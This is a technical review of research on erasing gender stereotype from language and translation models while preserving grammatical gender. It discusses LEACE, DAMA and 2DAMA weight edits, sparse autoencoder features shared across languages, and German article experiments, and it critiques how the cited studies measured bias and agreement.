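Both assumptions differ from the condition derived above. The *enfermera* example satisfies the first, because an activation that contains both labels determines both, but grammatical gender still loses 36 percent of its explained variance after erasure. The second concerns angles before whitening, but the relevant angles are those after whitening. Limisiewicz and colleagues never use the first assumption in their proof. To apply the second, they treat the whitening matrix as one that preserves angles, which is not true in general.

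The theorem can fail even when both assumptions hold. Keep the same 100 job titles, but let the activation have the entries

x₁ = (y − 0.6z) / 0.64  and  x₂ = (z − 0.6y) / 0.64

The first entry of the activation covaries only with grammatical gender and the second only with stereotype, so k = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1) are at right angles. The activation also determines both labels exactly. But erasing the stereotype changes the covariance with grammatical gender from (1, 0) to (1, −0.6), and the explained variance again falls to 0.64. The theorem becomes correct if the second assumption requires k and c to be at right angles after whitening.

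Limisiewicz and colleagues assume conditional independence, but they call it a strong requirement that is unlikely to hold for the signals inside a real model. They say their method's main drawback is that stereotype and factual gender are probably correlated. They suspect that models learn this correlation from their training text, where the distinction between the two kinds of cue is often unclear and depends on context. Their practical algorithm lacks the guarantee and uses an adjustable threshold to decide which dimensions to erase.

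### What a non-linear layer can still recover

These guarantees concern linear classifiers, but the later layers of a language model are not linear. In the *enfermera* example, LEACE left readings of 0.4 or −0.4 where the form fits the stereotype and 1.6 or −1.6 where it doesn't. A non-linear classifier could recover the stereotype every time from the size and sign of the reading.

Stronger methods try to close this gap. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces *Obliviator*, a method that removes non-linear traces step by step and tracks how much useful information is lost in the process. Less was lost in more capable models, whose representations keep different properties further apart. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports almost complete erasure of gender from GloVe word vectors.

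Complete erasure would make the conflict with grammar worse. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes an ideal case in which the edited activation is fully independent of the concept but, combined with the true concept label, is enough to reconstruct the original. Such an edit keeps all the information that is separate from the concept, but grammatical gender isn't fully separate from stereotype when the two are correlated. If a word's exact gender could be recovered from the edited activation, the stereotype could be partly predicted from it too, so the activation wouldn't be independent of stereotype. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) likewise warns that perfect erasure may remove other information.

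### Readable and used information

The formulas so far measure the information a classifier could extract. A model may not use that information, in which case losing it won't harm agreement.

Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model still predicted missing words. Erasure had only a mild effect until layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Previous work had found that linear probes predict part of speech most accurately from earlier layers. So the layer where a probe is most accurate is a poor guide to where an edit will do damage.

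They then erased part of speech from every layer of several text-generating models, fitting each layer's edit after applying the earlier ones. In LLaMA 7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the model relied on part-of-speech information. But SAL, a cruder eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between the entries of a representation, raised the error to 3.24. Using SAL alone would have greatly overstated the model's dependence on part of speech.

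Conversely, a model can stop showing a property but still store it. Samanta and colleagues trained their small network to suppress one feature in its output while its internal representation stayed fixed. The output then predicted whether the feature was present no better than chance, scoring 0.505 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised the score to 0.815. A model that stops calling nurses "she" may likewise still store the association, and a small later change could expose it.

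Belrose and colleagues ask for similar experiments on concepts much narrower than part of speech, and grammatical gender would be a natural choice. A researcher could fit LEACE to erase stereotype once on ordinary text and once on a crossed sample, and remove a random direction as a control. If *la enfermera está cansado* became more likely only after the edit fitted on ordinary text, the probable cause would be the correlation between gender and stereotype in that text. If both LEACE edits had that effect and the control did not, the more likely cause would be overlap between gender and stereotype inside the model.

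## What happens when stereotype is erased inside a translation model?

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz and colleagues turned concept erasure into a permanent edit and tested it on a translation model. The gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences narrowed in German, Czech and Russian, but the model's bias towards masculine forms appears to have grown in Czech and Russian. They scored only the gender of profession nouns, so the results don't show whether adjectives and verbs still agree with those nouns.

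### From "The salesperson laughed because" to edited weights

The method extends DAMA, an earlier method for English that *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) introduced for the LLaMA models. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which brings in information from other words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Both add their output to the activation.

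To find where stereotype enters, the researchers gave the model prompts that name a profession and lead up to a pronoun. They added noise to the profession, restored the original output of one feed-forward block at a time, and measured how much of the preference for "he" or "she" returned. The effects were strongest in the lowest layers at the profession and in the upper-middle layers at the last word of the prompt. They chose to edit the upper-middle layers, which seemed to carry less information about factual gender.

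For each prompt, DAMA records the vector u that enters the last weight matrix W of the feed-forward part. It then searches for the output that would make "he" the most likely next word, and does the same for "she" and "they". A penalty discourages outputs that would disturb the model's other predictions. Next, DAMA finds the directions in which the layer's real output, Wu, best predicts these gendered outputs. A projection P removes those directions, and the edit stores

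W′ = PW

in place of W. The layer now produces PWu for every word in every text. The edits described so far leave the stored weights alone, but this one rewrites them and needs no extra computation afterwards.

DAMA removed too much. To measure its effect, Limisiewicz and colleagues took the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she" after each profession and fitted

y = a_s·x_s + a_f·x_f + b

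where x_s and x_f are human ratings of the word's stereotype and factual gender, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). In LLaMA 7B, the stereotype coefficient a_s fell from 0.235 to −0.005, but the factual coefficient a_f fell from 0.320 to 0.038. A word like "waitress" had almost stopped influencing the pronoun.

The 2025 method, 2DAMA, makes two changes. It finds the directions with LEACE, so researchers don't have to choose how many in advance, and it keeps those that mainly encode factual gender. For the stereotype signal, Limisiewicz and colleagues put 219 professions into 11 sentence templates, which gives 2,409 prompts per language. For the factual signal, they put 13 pairs such as king/queen and chairman/chairwoman into the same templates, which gives 286 prompts.

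The translation prompts stop just before a word that shows gender. For "This is the nurse", the prompt ends at the German *Das ist*, and the next word must be *der* or *die*. For "I was a nurse two years ago", it ends at the Czech *Před dvěma lety jsem*, and the next word must be *byl* (masculine) or *byla* (feminine). The edits start about two-thirds of the way up the model, at layer 26 in models with 13 billion parameters, and skip the top two layers.

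### A rule printed backwards

LEACE identifies dimensions to erase, and 2DAMA uses a threshold t to choose which of them to keep. The preprint says to erase dimensions whose correlation with factual gender is t times higher than their correlation with stereotype. That would erase the factual gender information the method is supposed to protect. The published version repeats the sentence, but one of its figure captions gives the opposite rule, which is to keep a dimension if its stereotype covariance is below the threshold.

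The caption must be right, because Limisiewicz and colleagues report that a higher t preserves more factual gender. They call t a "bias-to-feature threshold", which suggests a ratio. If f and b measure how strongly a dimension varies with factual gender and with stereotype, the working rule is probably

keep the dimension if b < t·f

The table applies this rule to three invented dimensions, using the two thresholds from the translation experiments.

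| Invented dimension | f | b | t = 0.05 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly factual | 0.90 | 0.02 | keep | keep |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.20 | erase | keep |
| Mostly stereotype | 0.02 | 0.05 | erase | erase |

The mixed dimension is hard to handle because no value of t can separate its factual gender from its stereotype. A strict threshold loses the factual gender, and a loose one leaves the stereotype in the model.

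### How much factual gender survives in English

The next table shows the stereotype coefficient, followed by the factual coefficient, for three models. The middle column shows the model edited without the exemption for factual gender.

| Model | Unedited | DAMA with LEACE | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 / 0.311 | 0.118 / 0.171 | 0.128 / 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 / 0.322 | 0.098 / 0.159 | 0.119 / 0.206 |
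| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 / 0.333 | 0.084 / 0.157 | 0.140 / 0.209 |

2DAMA reduced the influence of stereotype by 45 to 51 percent and that of factual gender by 36 to 40 percent. Its exemption worked best in Llama 2 13B, where it restored 0.047 of the factual coefficient but also 0.021 of the stereotype coefficient. In Llama 3 it restored 0.052 of the factual coefficient and 0.056 of the stereotype coefficient, which is roughly what a weaker edit might have done. The original DAMA, which has no exemption, cut the stereotype coefficient by 45 percent and the factual coefficient by 37 percent in the first LLaMA 13B.

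The exemption does better on a second English test, WinoBias, which asks which of two people a pronoun refers to. Its ΔS compares accuracy instead of F1 scores. In Llama 3, ΔS fell from 36.8 to 18.8 without the exemption and to 18.7 with it, so keeping the extra factual gender did not worsen ΔS on this test.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also measured what 2DAMA erased from each of the 12 edited layers of Llama 2 13B. It removed about 99 percent of the covariance with stereotype, but also between 54 and 69 percent of the covariance with factual gender, so "preserved" means that 31 to 46 percent remains. The edit kept 12 to 22 dimensions per layer and erased 304 to 782. Factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions with high covariance, while stereotype was spread over hundreds with low covariance, which makes a partial separation possible, at least in English. They don't report the same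 measurement for the translation model.

The model lost 99 percent of the stereotype signal in these layers but kept about half of its stereotyped behaviour, probably because the edit removes the signal only from what the feed-forward parts add. Gender information that attention or earlier layers have already put into the activation can still reach the pronoun.

General performance changed little in the 13B model. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 19.68 to 19.90. In the 7B model it rose from 21.28 to 23.66.

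### German and Czech

Limisiewicz and colleagues edited 11 layers of ALMA-R 13B, a version of Llama 2 further trained for translation. They scored it on WinoMT and on BUG, the collection of naturally occurring sentences introduced in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*. The last column is chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one.

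| Language and edit | WinoMT ΔS | WinoMT ΔG | BUG ΔS | BUG ΔG | chrF from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, unedited | 30.5 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 32.5 | 58.1 |
| German, DAMA with LEACE | 20.5 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 33.6 | 55.4 |
| German, 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 27.8 | 54.8 |
| German, 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 7.7 | 28.4 | 55.4 |
| Czech, unedited | 26.3 | 2.1 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 53.8 |
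| Czech, DAMA with LEACE | 21.6 | 17.7 | 10.4 | 18.0 | 50.1 |
| Czech, 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 49.9 |
| Czech, 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 50.4 |

German is the favourable case. With the strict threshold, ΔS fell by about 8 points on WinoMT and ΔG stayed almost the same. The loose threshold overshot, moving ΔG from 3.7 to −10.1, which means the model now did clearly better on women than on men. This is further from balance than the original, although the paper marks lower ΔG as better.

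In Czech, the strict threshold also cut ΔS by about 8 points, but ΔG rose from 2.1 to 14.6. A shift towards the masculine can lower ΔS without making more translations correct, as the always-masculine system showed. The paper reports neither accuracy nor the ratio of masculine to feminine translations, so we can't tell how much of the Czech improvement came from such a shift. The loose threshold roughly halved both changes (ΔS fell by 3.9 points instead of 8.3, and ΔG rose by 5.1 instead of 12.5), so on WinoMT the threshold mostly controlled the strength of the edit. The results on BUG look better, since ΔS fell from 11.7 to 4.5 while ΔG rose by less than 2 points.

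Translation quality fell mainly when translating out of English. chrF dropped by 3.9 points for English to Czech and 3.3 for English to German, but by only 0.5 for Czech to English and 0.3 for German to English. COMET, a neural measure trained to match human ratings, also fell, from 89.7 to 88.5 into Czech and from 86.7 to 85.1 into German. The exemption for factual gender didn't help preserve quality, since the edit without it scored slightly higher on chrF in both languages.

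Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that part of the edited model's lower score may come from the test texts, which could mention men more often and so favour a biased model. That explanation doesn't fit Czech well, where the edited model seems to have shifted further towards the masculine. Errors in grammatical agreement would lower chrF, because wrong endings match fewer characters, but other changes of wording would lower it too.

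### Editing in one language, testing in another

If languages share a representation of stereotype, an edit fitted on German prompts should also help in Czech. The next table shows ΔS, then ΔG, on WinoMT after edits fitted on different prompts. Limisiewicz and colleagues wrote no Russian prompts, so every Russian result measures transfer from other languages.

| Prompts used for the edit | German | Czech | Russian |
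|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 / 3.7 | 26.3 / 2.1 | 10.2 / 25.7 |
| English | 28.5 / 11.1 | 21.2 / 7.9 | 7.0 / 31.4 |
| German | 14.4 / 3.3 | 15.1 / 21.6 | 4.0 / 31.3 |
| Czech | 24.3 / 6.2 | 17.2 / 14.6 | 3.9 / 32.0 |
| All three | 24.0 / 8.1 | 18.7 / 23.2 | 1.3 / 33.4 |

After an edit with German prompts, the German ΔS is 14.4 here but 22.6 in the main results, even though the threshold, number of layers and ΔG are the same. The Czech figures also differ, but only by 0.8. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the true reduction in German could be anywhere from about 8 to 16 points.

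German prompts lowered the Czech ΔS even more than Czech prompts did, but they also raised the Czech ΔG to 21.6. The clearest evidence of transfer is from Czech to German, where Czech prompts lowered ΔS by 6.2 points and raised ΔG by only 2.5. English prompts, which ask for "he" or "she", did little to improve the German results.

The Russian scores are weak evidence that the edit removed a stereotype shared with Russian. After the edit with all three sets of prompts, ΔS fell almost to zero, from an already low 10.2 to 1.3, but ΔG rose from 25.7 to 33.4. A stronger masculine default would produce the same pattern.

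Scoring only the noun also makes the Russian ΔG hard to interpret, because it would record the doctor in *vrač ustala* as a man. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* gives an example from another translation system, OPUS-MT. For a female courier who thanked someone, the system always used the masculine noun *perevozčik*, but followed it sometimes with the feminine verb *poblagodarila* and sometimes with the masculine *poblagodaril*. A measure based on the noun's gender found no variation in these translations, while one that compared whole sentences did.

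The stereotype labels may fit these languages poorly as well. The preprint of *Dual Debiasing* notes that women made up over 70 percent of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in 2021, against 36 percent in the United States. Limisiewicz and colleagues add that "doctor" has a weaker male association, or even a female one, in many Slavic and Baltic languages. WinoMT would count a female doctor as anti-stereotypical in all these languages.

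### A Ukrainian mechanic who is always a woman

Two studies of OPUS-MT tried a narrower edit. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (Iluz, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) changed only the tables of word vectors that the system uses to read English and write the translation. Removing gender from every entry in a table garbled the translations. The edit worked best when limited to professions that the system stores as a single token.

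Iluz and colleagues measured accuracy on the 1,584 WinoMT sentences that go against stereotype. It rose from 57.7 to 61.9 percent in German and from 45.6 to 48.4 percent in Hebrew, but only from 41.0 to 41.2 percent in Russian. They suggest that Russian gained less because fewer of its professions are single tokens (59 percent, against 83 percent in German). A system that always chose the masculine form would get about half of these sentences right, so the Hebrew rise alone doesn't rule out a shift toward the masculine.

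A manual check of the Hebrew translations is more convincing. One version of the edit changed 184 of them. The main profession's gender went from wrong to right in 32 percent of these and from right to wrong in 3 percent. In some of the others, the second person's gender changed. For example, an auditor went from a man to a woman, although the English didn't specify the auditor's gender. The check covered only professions, so it didn't test agreement either.

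*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* applied the same kind of edit to translation into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian, and gender accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in each. Sampling 128 translations of one sentence about a mechanic showed larger changes. When the English used "she", the edit raised the number of feminine nouns from 43 to 55 in Spanish and from 72 to 128 in Ukrainian. But when the English used "they", the Ukrainian noun went from always masculine to always feminine. The edit had replaced a masculine default with a feminine one, which would have scored as a complete success on a test with only "she" sentences.

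### *Der Tisch* and *die Lampe*

The words that 2DAMA targets are agreement forms. When the English noun is "mechanic", stereotype can influence the choice between *der* and *die*. When it is "table" or "lamp", grammar determines the article, and only *der Tisch* and *die Lampe* are correct. The same feed-forward layers may well help with both choices.

The procedure has no step that protects gender agreement with nouns for objects, such as *Tisch* and *Lampe*. All 13 factual pairs name people, so the method keeps a dimension only if it helps distinguish words like "king" and "queen". Agreement with object nouns would survive if it relied on those dimensions or on ones the edit never touches, but Limisiewicz and colleagues don't test whether it does.

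German case adds another risk. *Der* is masculine in *Das ist der König* ("This is the king") but feminine in *mit der Königin* ("with the queen"). In three of the 11 German templates, *der* is the feminine answer. This is good design because it stops the edit from simply making one word less likely. But the edit also has to separate gender from case, and a failure could produce errors such as *mit der König*.

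WinoMT would miss most of this damage because it doesn't check adjectives or verbs. In Czech, a translation such as *Doktorka byl unavený* ("The doctor was tired", with a feminine noun but a masculine verb and adjective) would still be scored as correct. Savoldi and colleagues had already criticised tests that check only profession nouns and not the words that must agree with them.

Later work doesn't seem to have filled the gap. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) cites DAMA and switches off selected neurons in the feed-forward layers. People checked whether the rewritten sentences kept their meaning and showed the intended gender, but all the sentences were in English. A researcher could first check 2DAMA with existing methods, by having ALMA-R translate "This is the table", "This is the lamp" and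 a few hundred similar sentences before and after the edit and counting the wrong articles.

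## Which internal features carry grammatical gender, and are they shared across languages?

Edits fitted on German prompts also changed a model's Czech and Russian translations, which suggests that the model's representations of gender in these languages partly overlap. Studies of model internals partly support this, and one found a feature that matters for gender in fifteen languages. But gender also has language-specific components. In addition, most experiments that changed a model's output tested the gender of people, not of nouns like *mesa*.

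### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single neuron is often a poor target for an edit because it responds to several unrelated things. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) cite a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so switching it off would affect all four.

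A sparse autoencoder looks for cleaner units. It rewrites each activation x as

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + ε

Each v is a unit vector in the direction of one feature, and each f is a number that shows how active that feature is. The vector b is constant, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The dictionary contains many more directions than x has entries, but almost every f is zero for any given word. The dictionaries in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models select an output language, contain tens of thousands of features or more, of which only hundreds are active at once.

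To compute the f values, the autoencoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets low values to zero. Training adjusts its weights to minimise

reconstruction error + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers do not specify gender anywhere in this procedure. They work out what a feature represents afterwards, by reading the texts that activate it most.

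Brinkmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, which learned mostly from English text, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. Each autoencoder has about 33,000 features, eight times the number of entries in an activation. The autoencoders were trained mostly on English text, so the researchers tested the Llama autoencoder in nine languages by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. On a scale where 0 means deleting the activations and 1 means leaving them unchanged, the model scored 0.93 in English and French, 0.90 in German and 0.81 in Chinese. None of the nine languages was Slavic or Semitic, so the quality of the features in Russian or Hebrew is less certain.

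### Feature 22860

To find features for grammar, Brinkmann and colleagues used sentences in 23 languages in which linguists had labelled the grammatical properties of every word. The languages include five Romance and four Slavic ones (Czech, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian), Arabic and Hebrew. For each language and property, they trained a probe on the sum of a text's activations. One probe might detect masculine gender in Polish, for example.

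They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a probe's answer by comparing two texts with different answers:

effect ≈ (f in the second text − f in the first) × slope

The slope is how quickly the probe's output changes as the feature becomes more active. The product approximates the effect of copying that one feature from the second text into the first, so the researchers don't have to run the model separately for each of the 33,000 features.

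For each language and property, they kept the 32 features with the largest effects. Across all grammatical properties, the overlap between languages reached at most 50 percent, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features on their lists. Two lists of 32 with 50 percent overlap have about 21 features in common, whereas two random lists would usually have none. Overlap was higher for properties found in more languages, such as number. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it, which presumably include the Romance, Slavic and Semitic ones.

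Next, the researchers ablated every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages. In Llama 3, average probe accuracy fell to 61 percent, not far above chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 percent, so that quarter accounts for most of the drop. The probes depended much less on features that appeared on only one language's list.

These averages cover all the grammatical properties, so the figure for gender could be higher or lower. They also measure only what a probe can detect, which may not be what the model uses to choose between *blanca* and *blanco*.

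The larger problem for removing a stereotype is that the labels don't distinguish *mesa* from *reina*, since both nouns are feminine. A feature that helps the probe could respond to nouns for things, to words for women, or to both. A researcher could easily check this by measuring how active feature 22860 is on *mesa*, on *reina* and on the English words "queen" and "nurse". If it responded to all four, ablating it to remove the stereotype about nurses would probably also weaken agreement with *mesa*.

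Earlier studies of neurons also found partial sharing. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 grammatical categories in 43 languages and found significant overlap between the neurons that encode the same category in different languages. The overlap varied by category and was larger for closely related languages and those with more training text. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that languages share neurons for agreement in models that generate text from left to right.

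Stańczak's thesis, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), adds that languages overlap less in grammatical categories with more possible values. Xiao and Li also cite evidence that gender information transfers better between languages with similar gender categories, and that belonging to the same language family matters less. If so, Spanish may share more of its gender representation with Hebrew, which also has two genders, than with Russian, which has three. None of these studies tested that comparison directly.

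### Masculine features that also carry number

Features for different grammatical properties also overlap. Brinkmann and colleagues compared the shared features for pairs of values, such as masculine and past tense. On average, two values had 13.9 percent of their features in common, but masculine and singular had 40.6 percent. The researchers attribute this to words that mark both at once. French *il* and Hebrew *hu*, "he", are both masculine and singular, and changing either property changes the word. The link is even closer in Russian, where masculine endings are also always singular.

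An edit aimed at masculine features could therefore damage number agreement. A test that offers the model only *blanca* and *blanco* would not detect this, so it should include the plural *blancas* among the wrong answers.

### Steering a translation with one feature

Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether a single feature can change what a model writes. They had the model translate sentences while they held one feature at a fixed value c:

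x′ = x + (c − f)v

Setting the feature to a fixed value c closes any gap between "nurse" and "doctor" on that feature, which adding the same amount to every word would not do. The researchers set c to a multiple of the highest activity seen in 20 million tokens of text, and applied the edit only to the last token at each step of generation.

They picked one feature each for gender, number and tense by looking at what activated it. The gender tests used English, French and German, with 64 examples per setting. In one English pair, "When Sam was at the park" continues with "he", and the same sentence with "Sarah" continues with "she". The French pairs are similar, such as *Louis a accepté, parce qu'il* ("Louis accepted because he") and *Charlotte a accepté, parce qu'elle*.

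After each translation, the researchers used probes to check whether the intended property had changed and whether any others had changed with it. Editing one feature was often enough to change the intended property, though not for every concept. The other properties rarely changed, so the researchers describe the edits as generally selective.

That selectivity covers only grammatical properties such as number and tense. Brinkmann and colleagues had no probe for stereotype, so a feature that also made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man could still have counted as selective. The probes also sum activations over the whole text, so they are unsuited to detecting broken agreement. If a translation contained *Louis est fatiguée* ("Louis is tired", with a feminine adjective), the gender probe might classify it as a successful change to feminine.

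Names such as Louis and Charlotte indicate a person's gender, so these sentences test factual gender. Changing *il* to *elle* after *Louis* counts as a success here but would be an error in an edit meant to remove stereotype. None of the sentences test whether *la table* stays feminine when the feature for people's gender is changed.

Steering was also unreliable. The researchers had to tune c for each concept and language, and extreme values sometimes made the model repeat one token indefinitely. Some features with a large effect on a probe seemed to have little effect on the text. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that a simple difference between group averages, like the centroid method, can steer a model better than autoencoder features can.

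### From *Ivan* to *Marija*

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) raise two further objections to sparse autoencoders in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. Other researchers have found seemingly interpretable features in models with random, untrained weights, and two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. A second autoencoder might therefore split feature 22860 into several or have no equivalent.

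Their alternative, distributed alignment search, starts from a behaviour and looks for a direction that controls it. Take the sentence openings "James lied because" and "Mary lied because", which a model would normally continue with "he" and "she". Let b be an activation from the first and s the matching activation from the second. The method replaces b with

b′ = b + ((s − b)·a)a

where a is a direction of length one. If James has a reading of 2 along a and Mary has −1, the edit gives James a reading of −1 and changes nothing at right angles to a. Training adjusts a until this swap makes the model predict "she". The researchers then test the direction on 100 new sentence pairs.

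The researchers learned a separate direction for each language and applied it to the others. The gender test covered 13 languages: English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Bulgarian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For example, a direction learned from English names could be tested on the Russian names *Ivan* and *Marija* and the pronouns *on* ("he") and *ona* ("she"). The four models had between 1 billion and 3.4 billion parameters.

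Directions transferred between languages significantly better than the controls. One control measured whether the same swap also affected unrelated words such as "dog" and "give", and another applied the swap to different grammatical constructions.

Transfer was weaker between languages whose syntax differed more, which the researchers calculated from a database of syntactic properties. For each increase of one standard deviation in this difference, the transfer score for gender fell by 0.32 to 0.50, depending on which word of the sentence they edited. Language family explained less, because languages didn't group cleanly by family when the researchers compared their patterns of transfer.

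Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the amount of training text matters little, but the evidence for this is weakest for gender. In the one model whose training data they could examine, languages central to the transfer network tended to be syntactically similar to the others (correlation 0.85) and to have more training text (0.72). With only 13 languages, these two explanations are hard to separate.

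This experiment also tests representations of people's gender. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have no grammatical gender, so a direction that works in them can't represent it. The direction probably represents whether a name belongs to a man or a woman, which an edit that targets stereotypes should leave unchanged.

For number agreement, the researchers checked that a direction learned with "is" and "are" also worked with "has" and "have". They couldn't do the same for gender, because no other pair of pronouns works across all the languages. Word endings would be a good substitute in some languages. If swapping the reading of *Ivan* for that of *Marija* also changed the Russian verb *ustal* to *ustala*, the direction would affect agreement as well as pronouns. The Russian test sentences already contain verbs such as *chodil* and *chodila* ("walked"), but the researchers supplied these verbs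 and measured only the pronoun that followed.

### Why removal doesn't travel as well as prediction

In *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) show that two languages can share the strongest gender directions while other gender directions are specific to one language. They used short biographies in English, French and Spanish, labelled for the person's gender from names and pronouns. For each biography, they averaged the activations in the last layer of the multilingual encoder mBERT.

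A classifier trained in one language worked almost as well in the others. One trained on Spanish biographies was right 97.3 percent of the time in English, compared with 99.3 percent for one trained in English. The researchers then removed gender with the older erasure method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction it uses. They deleted 100 directions per language and trained new classifiers on what was left.

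| Language of the biographies | Before removal | After removal fitted on English | After removal fitted on French | After removal fitted on Spanish | Always guessing "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3 | 53.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 | 53.7 |
| French | 97.8 | 95.1 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 71.5 |
| Spanish | 85.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 72.5 | 72.6 |

Removal fitted on the same language reduced the classifier to guessing. Removal fitted on another language did almost nothing.

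The order of the deleted directions explains the difference. The first English and French directions had a cosine of 0.777, the second pair 0.597 and the third pair 0.453. Across all pairs of the 100 directions, the average absolute cosine was only 0.037, close to the roughly 0.03 expected for random directions in a space this large. One shared direction is enough for a classifier to work in a new language, but removal fails if any useful direction remains. Even for the best-matched pair, deleting the French direction removes only 0.777², or about 60 percent, of a reading along the English one.

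The apparent conflict with the translation edits that carried over from one language to another may come from a difference in measurement. Those experiments scored the model's output, while Gonen and colleagues measured what a new classifier could recover. A model's choice of words may depend mainly on the few strong directions that languages share, even if weaker ones still encode gender.

Removing gender also made professions harder to predict, but mainly in the language used to fit the removal. In Spanish, accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 57.8 to 51.8 percent after a removal fitted on Spanish, but only to 57.1 percent after one fitted on English. Both removed 100 directions, so the number of directions can't explain the larger loss. The researchers attribute it to the correlation between gender and profession.

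The labels describe people, so the experiment doesn't show where mBERT stores the gender of nouns for things. But the French and Spanish biographies would also contain adjectives and participles that agree with the person, so some of the language-specific directions may reflect agreement. If so, an edit fitted on English would largely spare Spanish agreement but would also leave much of the information about people's gender in place.

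Autoencoders also find language-specific features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes one in an early layer that responds mostly to Bulgarian word endings and occasionally to those of other languages. The feature's description covers tense, number, gender, case and aspect, so ablating it to remove masculine or feminine forms would probably damage much more than gender.

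### *Der* in three places

Features can also be shared within one language, between grammatical contexts that should stay separate. German is a useful test because the same article has several functions.

| Gender | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The German article *der* appears in both *der König* ("the king", nominative) and *mit der Königin* ("with the queen", dative). A model that tracked gender and case separately would treat the two uses differently, while one that had memorised common phrases might not. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) compared these possibilities in six models with 109 million to 3.2 billion parameters.

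Their method, GRADIEND, edits a model's weights. The researchers hide an article in a German sentence and calculate the gradient, which shows how each weight would have to change to make the correct article more likely. They do the same for a wrong article. A small network learns to compress a gradient into a single number between −1 and 1 and expand that number into a change to the weights. The researchers then add a multiple of this change to the model's weights.

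Each run of the method targets one switch between two cells of the table, such as nominative masculine and nominative feminine. Its training data also includes the other ten cells, with an instruction to leave them unchanged.

If the method learns to turn the nominative *die* (feminine) into *der* (masculine) by changing gender in general, it should also turn the feminine dative *der* into *dem* after *mit*. The probability of *der* in feminine datives and genitives should then fall. Instead, it rose in every model except Llama, so the edit may simply have made the word *der* more likely.

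Edits for case also affected contexts they didn't target. In GermanBERT, an edit to push the model from *der* toward *die* in feminine genitives raised the probability of *die* by 1.85 percentage points there, and by 0.66 points in masculine nominatives, where *der* is correct and both the gender and the case differ. On neutral sentences without articles, the change was only 0.18 points.

Most of the shifts were below one percentage point, partly because Drechsel and colleagues used only changes that preserved at least 99 percent of the model's general performance. These shifts show that the contexts are connected inside the model, but not that an edited model would often write *die König*.

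The researchers also compared the 1,000 weights that each edit changed most. For edits that swapped the same two articles in different contexts, the highest overlap averaged 75 to 90 percent, depending on the articles. In a control group of edits involving different articles, it averaged 38.9 percent. The number of pairs compared doesn't explain this difference. Taking the highest overlap favours groups with more pairs, but the control group had six, while the group for *das* and *die* had only one and reached 75.6 percent.

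Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models partly memorise which article goes with which context. The results are evidence against a single rule that an edit could change in isolation. But even a model that tracked gender and case perfectly would finally have to turn three combinations of them into the same word, *der*. If the edit changed weights near that final step, all three would shift without the model having memorised any phrases.

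The Llama result is weak evidence that larger models separate the contexts better, because Llama normally predicts each word only from the words before it, so it predicts the article without the noun that follows. The researchers had to add a classifier that also used the words after the gap, and its accuracy was modest.

### What a model can share and what it must memorise

A model needs both abstract gender features and word-specific memory. Nouns for the same thing can differ in gender between languages, so a model has to store the gender of each noun in each language. Once it has retrieved the gender, a shared feature could carry it to the article and the adjective.

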